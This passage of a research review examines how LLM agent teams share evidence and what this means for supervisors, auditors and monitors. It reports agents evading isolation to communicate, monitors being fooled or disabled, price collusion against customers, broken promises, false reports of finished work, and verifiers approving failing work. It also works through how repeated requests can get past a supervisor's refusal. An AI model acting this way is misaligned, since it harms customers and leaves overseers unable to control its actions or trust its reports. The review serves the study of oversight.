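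The most capable models seem to cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. Chirra and colleagues had models write programs to play cooperative games, and the programs from weaker models also played less well with independently written partners.

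### Teams that split the evidence

In other experiments, researchers give each agent part of the evidence and compare the team with one agent that has everything.

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gives two agents a puzzle about colored shapes. Alice is given only the shapes' positions, and Bob only their colors. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles at every size tested, usually by sending each other all the information they had. GPT-4o solved 43% of the five-piece puzzles without feedback and 63% when told which of its own entries were wrong. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 11B solved none and tended to ignore their partner's messages.

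Alice can see that the colors are missing, so she knows what to ask for. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), the agents lack this clue because nobody tells them that their information differs. In one task, four agents choose between a hill, a city across a bridge and a town reached through a tunnel. All four read the same seven facts, which favor a wrong choice, and each also has one private fact. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge, though neither does alone.

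Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67% in teams and 98% as a single agent with all the facts. People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, discussion raised people's accuracy from 13% to 39%, and GPT-4.1's from 1% to 23%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of similar experiments in which human groups discussed shared information much more than information that only one member had.

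The agents could combine the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 teams were right 4% of the time, but 93% of the time when the software added each agent's facts to its first message. In a separate test on three tasks, telling agents to share everything raised accuracy only to 47%. So the main failure comes before the agents infer anything from what others have said. They don't account for the possibility that another agent has facts it hasn't shared, or that their own facts may be new to the others.

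This probably explains much of the difference from AsymPuzl, although the tasks differ in other ways. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, found a similar contrast between two versions of a task in which two agents planned a menu. In one version, the agents had separate numerical information about ingredients and guests' tastes. In the other, they had overlapping verbal descriptions of the tastes. In a third task, three agents divided up jobs. The table shows scores as a percentage of the best possible score, with the models' internal reasoning switched off.

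| Task | GPT-5.1 team | One GPT-5.1 agent with everything | DeepSeek-V3.2 team | One DeepSeek-V3.2 agent with everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menu, numerical information | 96 | 97 | 88 | 97 |
| Menu, verbal descriptions | 56 | 91 | 78 | 92 |
| Dividing up jobs | 80 | 92 | 53 | 80 |

GPT-5.1's team seems to have had more trouble reaching a menu that satisfied the constraints than using the descriptions to judge what the guests would like. Its score dropped to 56 because only 60% of its decisions were valid and invalid ones scored zero. The valid ones averaged about 93 (56 divided by 0.6), no worse than the single agent.

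Written records might help a team keep track of its evidence. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026), three agents had to find and defuse five simulated bombs. An agent could discover a bomb only by visiting its room, and then told the others in a shared chat. Every round, each agent also updated a written record of the bombs it knew about, its teammates' likely positions and recent messages.

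Teams running on o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored the full 90 points on maps of up to 16 rooms, 83 points on a 53-room map and 20 points on a 100-room map. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 80 points with five rooms to 7 points with 53 rooms, partly because only 13% of its actions on the larger map were valid. Every agent could read the whole map, and the number of bombs stayed the same, so the decline may be due more to trouble finding routes than to trouble sharing discoveries. No team played without the written record, so it is unclear whether the record helped. The agents also wrote the record themselves and could carry errors forward, whereas in Clue software maintained the table of possibilities.

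### When a supervisor refuses one agent

These failures could weaken human oversight of agent teams in several ways. One concerns refusals. Suppose an agent asks to send a file to an outside address and its supervisor says no. The refusal guides the other agents only if two things happen:

1. They see it. If it stays in a private exchange, the next agent may make the same request.
2. They infer what it covers. The supervisor may object to the file, the address or this particular agent, and each reason would rule out different requests.

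Repeated requests matter because supervisors make mistakes. If a supervisor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a request, and ten agents each make that request once, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

The first condition follows from how the agents are connected and needs no experiment. The second is largely an extrapolation. *CooperBench* shows agents disregarding a partner's announcements, which are different from refusals. Gumaan's experiments involve rejected moves, but the transcripts presented those moves as the model's own, and the models were very small. A suitable test would be to refuse one agent's request, show the refusal to a second agent, and count how often the second agent makes the same request or another one ruled out for the same reason. The test should also include permissible requests, because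 otherwise an agent that stopped making any requests would appear to have learned from the refusal.

Agents don't have to infer a rule if the environment enforces it. Software can block the outside address for every agent, whether or not they have heard about the refusal. *TeamBench* compared roles that existed only in the prompt with roles that the operating system enforced. Enforcement reduced verifiers' attempts to edit the code from 256 to 72, with no significant change in the pass rate. But cases where executors took over the planning rose from 261 to 416, so some of the role confusion shifted to the executors. Blocking failed moves had a similar side effect in Gumaan's games.

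Enforcement can also mean penalties. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied simulated markets in which agents could collude by restricting competition. On its tiered scale, where higher tiers mean more collusion, the median run scored 3.5 without rules, 3.0 when the prompt prohibited collusion and 2.0 when an institution issued warnings and fines. The prohibition had inconsistent effects, and GPT-5 Mini's average tier was higher with it than without it. Penalties worked better, but agents still triggered enforcement in 81 of 90 runs.

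Enforcement therefore has good experimental support when the supervisor can specify the forbidden act in advance. It helps less when a refusal depends on judgment, because the agents would still have to work out the reason for it. For example, the same message might be acceptable to one customer but mislead another.

### When an auditor asks what an agent believes

An auditor who wants to know why an agent acted may ask it, or read its messages and reasoning. The argument for distrusting the answer has three premises:

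1. The information that drives an agent's choice can differ from the belief it states.
2. The auditor uses the statement to predict or approve what the agent does next.
3. The auditor has no better evidence that would expose the difference.

The first premise has the most support, including the gap between stated and internal beliefs in poker. In shared work, Cemri and colleagues attribute 13.2% of failures to a mismatch between reasoning and action, and *CooperBench* reports broken promises. Both findings show that agents' words can be a poor guide to their actions. This can happen without any intention to deceive. For example, an agent may promise to add a safety check, lose track of it and report the work as finished.

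Agents' stated confidence can also mislead auditors. Pitre and colleagues found that agents became more confident during discussions even when their answers were wrong. An auditor who trusted the most confident agent, or took rising confidence as a sign of progress, could therefore choose a wrong answer.

However, there is evidence that the argument does not fully apply to the most advanced models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found in its June 2026 progress report that these models relied on plain-language reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. A model that needs to write out its steps reveals more than one asked about its beliefs afterwards. METR also found that monitoring systems caught many harmful behaviors, but varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled.

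Whether the second and third premises hold depends on the auditor. A programmer can run the tests instead of trusting an agent's claim that they pass, so a false claim does little harm. It would do more harm if the auditor were approving an irreversible action and had only the agent's explanation. None of the game studies measured whether people or models made worse decisions because of a gap between an agent's stated and internal beliefs, so this part of the argument is extrapolation. To test it, researchers could give one group of auditors a log of an agent's actions and another group the same log plus the agent's stated beliefs, then ask both to predict the next action. If the second group did worse, the statements would be misleading in practice.

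### When one model watches several agents

A company may use one model to monitor many agents. If the monitor checks each agent separately, it could miss a problem that only their combined actions reveal. Suppose one agent adds a new supplier, another raises the spending limit and a third schedules a large payment. Each action is routine, but together they may mean the company is about to pay a fraudulent invoice.

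Suppose fraud has a prior probability of 1%, and each of the three actions is twice as likely if there is fraud. One action raises the probability only to about 2%. If the actions are independent pieces of evidence, the three together give

odds of fraud = (1/99) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/99, or a probability of about 7.5%

A monitor that raises an alarm at 5% would catch the problem only by combining the three agents' actions. But if all three were following the same legitimate instruction, their actions would not be independent, and the monitor would count the same evidence more than once, as people can in an information cascade.

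This argument depends on two assumptions: that a team can fail in ways its members don't, and that a monitor has trouble recognizing this from separate actions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) supports the first and warns that agents can struggle to judge one another's competence. The evidence on the second is mixed. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, models usually combined facts correctly once they had all of them, which suggests that a monitor with complete records could do well. But those agents had a short list of relevant facts and a clear question, whereas a monitor has to find the three actions among thousands and may not know what it is looking for.

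Models do poorly on some related tasks, such as checking another agent's work. The verifiers in *TeamBench* approved 49% of the submissions that failed an automatic test, or 22% if a missing verdict counts as a refusal to approve. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it was finished. In one comparison using Gemini 3 Flash for every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. The 49% figure comes from small, cheap models, so stronger verifiers might do better.

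Pitre and colleagues tried to predict group errors one round before they began. For each kind of error, the table shows the chance that a method would rank a round just before the error above a round that was not just before one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Error to predict | Model acting as judge | Rule using the round number and any disagreement | Trained statistical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
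| Agreeing too early | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Failing to recover after a disagreement | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Failing to recover after an "unknown" answer | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

For the first two errors, the judge did only a little better than guessing and worse than a simple rule. The statistical model used only features such as changes of answer, disagreement and confidence, not the text of the messages. The judge may therefore have missed a pattern in the group's public moves that ordinary software could detect. However, these tests cover only one group discussing one question. No one appears to have tested whether a monitor can combine the separate actions of agents doing different jobs.

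Monitors also need to know which agents can influence one another. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

Structured shared records could make the monitor's job easier. It would read entries that record who did what, on whose authority and based on which earlier facts, instead of searching through conversations. The Clue table and the conversation map built by He and colleagues show that models answer better when software keeps track of the facts. For programming teams, *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents declare their intended changes so that software can check whether they conflict. Its larger evaluation is planned but not yet complete.

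Li and colleagues tested a simpler structure, in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts per round for two rounds, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarized the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80%, and two Gemini models improved to over 70%. But in every task, the facts that all agents had from the start favored a wrong option, so asking for objections pointed agents towards the facts they needed. The same procedure might lead groups away from a good option when the initial facts favor it. The experiment is strong evidence that structured discussion can bring out facts that only some agents hold, but it didn't test a monitor. Records can also contain false claims, since an agent that falsely reports finishing its work could enter the same claim in a table.

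### When agents coordinate against their supervisors

Better inference from others' moves would help with many of these problems, but it could also help agents cooperate in ways their supervisors don't want. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at competitive prices and 15 if both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 25 for one round, but then the rival cuts its price too and both earn 10. Undercutting gains 10 once and loses 5 in every later round, so each seller does better by keeping its price high if more than two rounds would follow the cut.

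The sellers can keep prices high without any agreement or messages, but each has to notice a rival's price cut, recognize it as a break from the earlier pattern, and respond. If an agent never learned from its rival's prices, the rival could undercut it without triggering a response, and customers would pay less.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) studied simulated markets with two sellers, in which another model repeatedly revised the strategic advice given to both. The sellers became better at keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, including in markets not used to develop the advice. This is direct evidence that agents can learn to coordinate against customers' interests, but weaker evidence that better inference was responsible, because the shared advice also gave both sellers the same strategy, much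 like a written convention in Hanabi.

Enforcement and shared records don't fully remove this risk. Penalties reduced collusion in *Institutional AI*, but a public record of every price also makes it easier for sellers to detect and punish a price cut. A supervisor may therefore want to give the monitor a complete record but show each agent only what its job requires. Researchers could test this by running the same markets twice, first showing rivals' past prices to both the sellers and the monitor, then only to the monitor. If prices were lower the second time, the sellers had probably been using each other's moves to keep them high.
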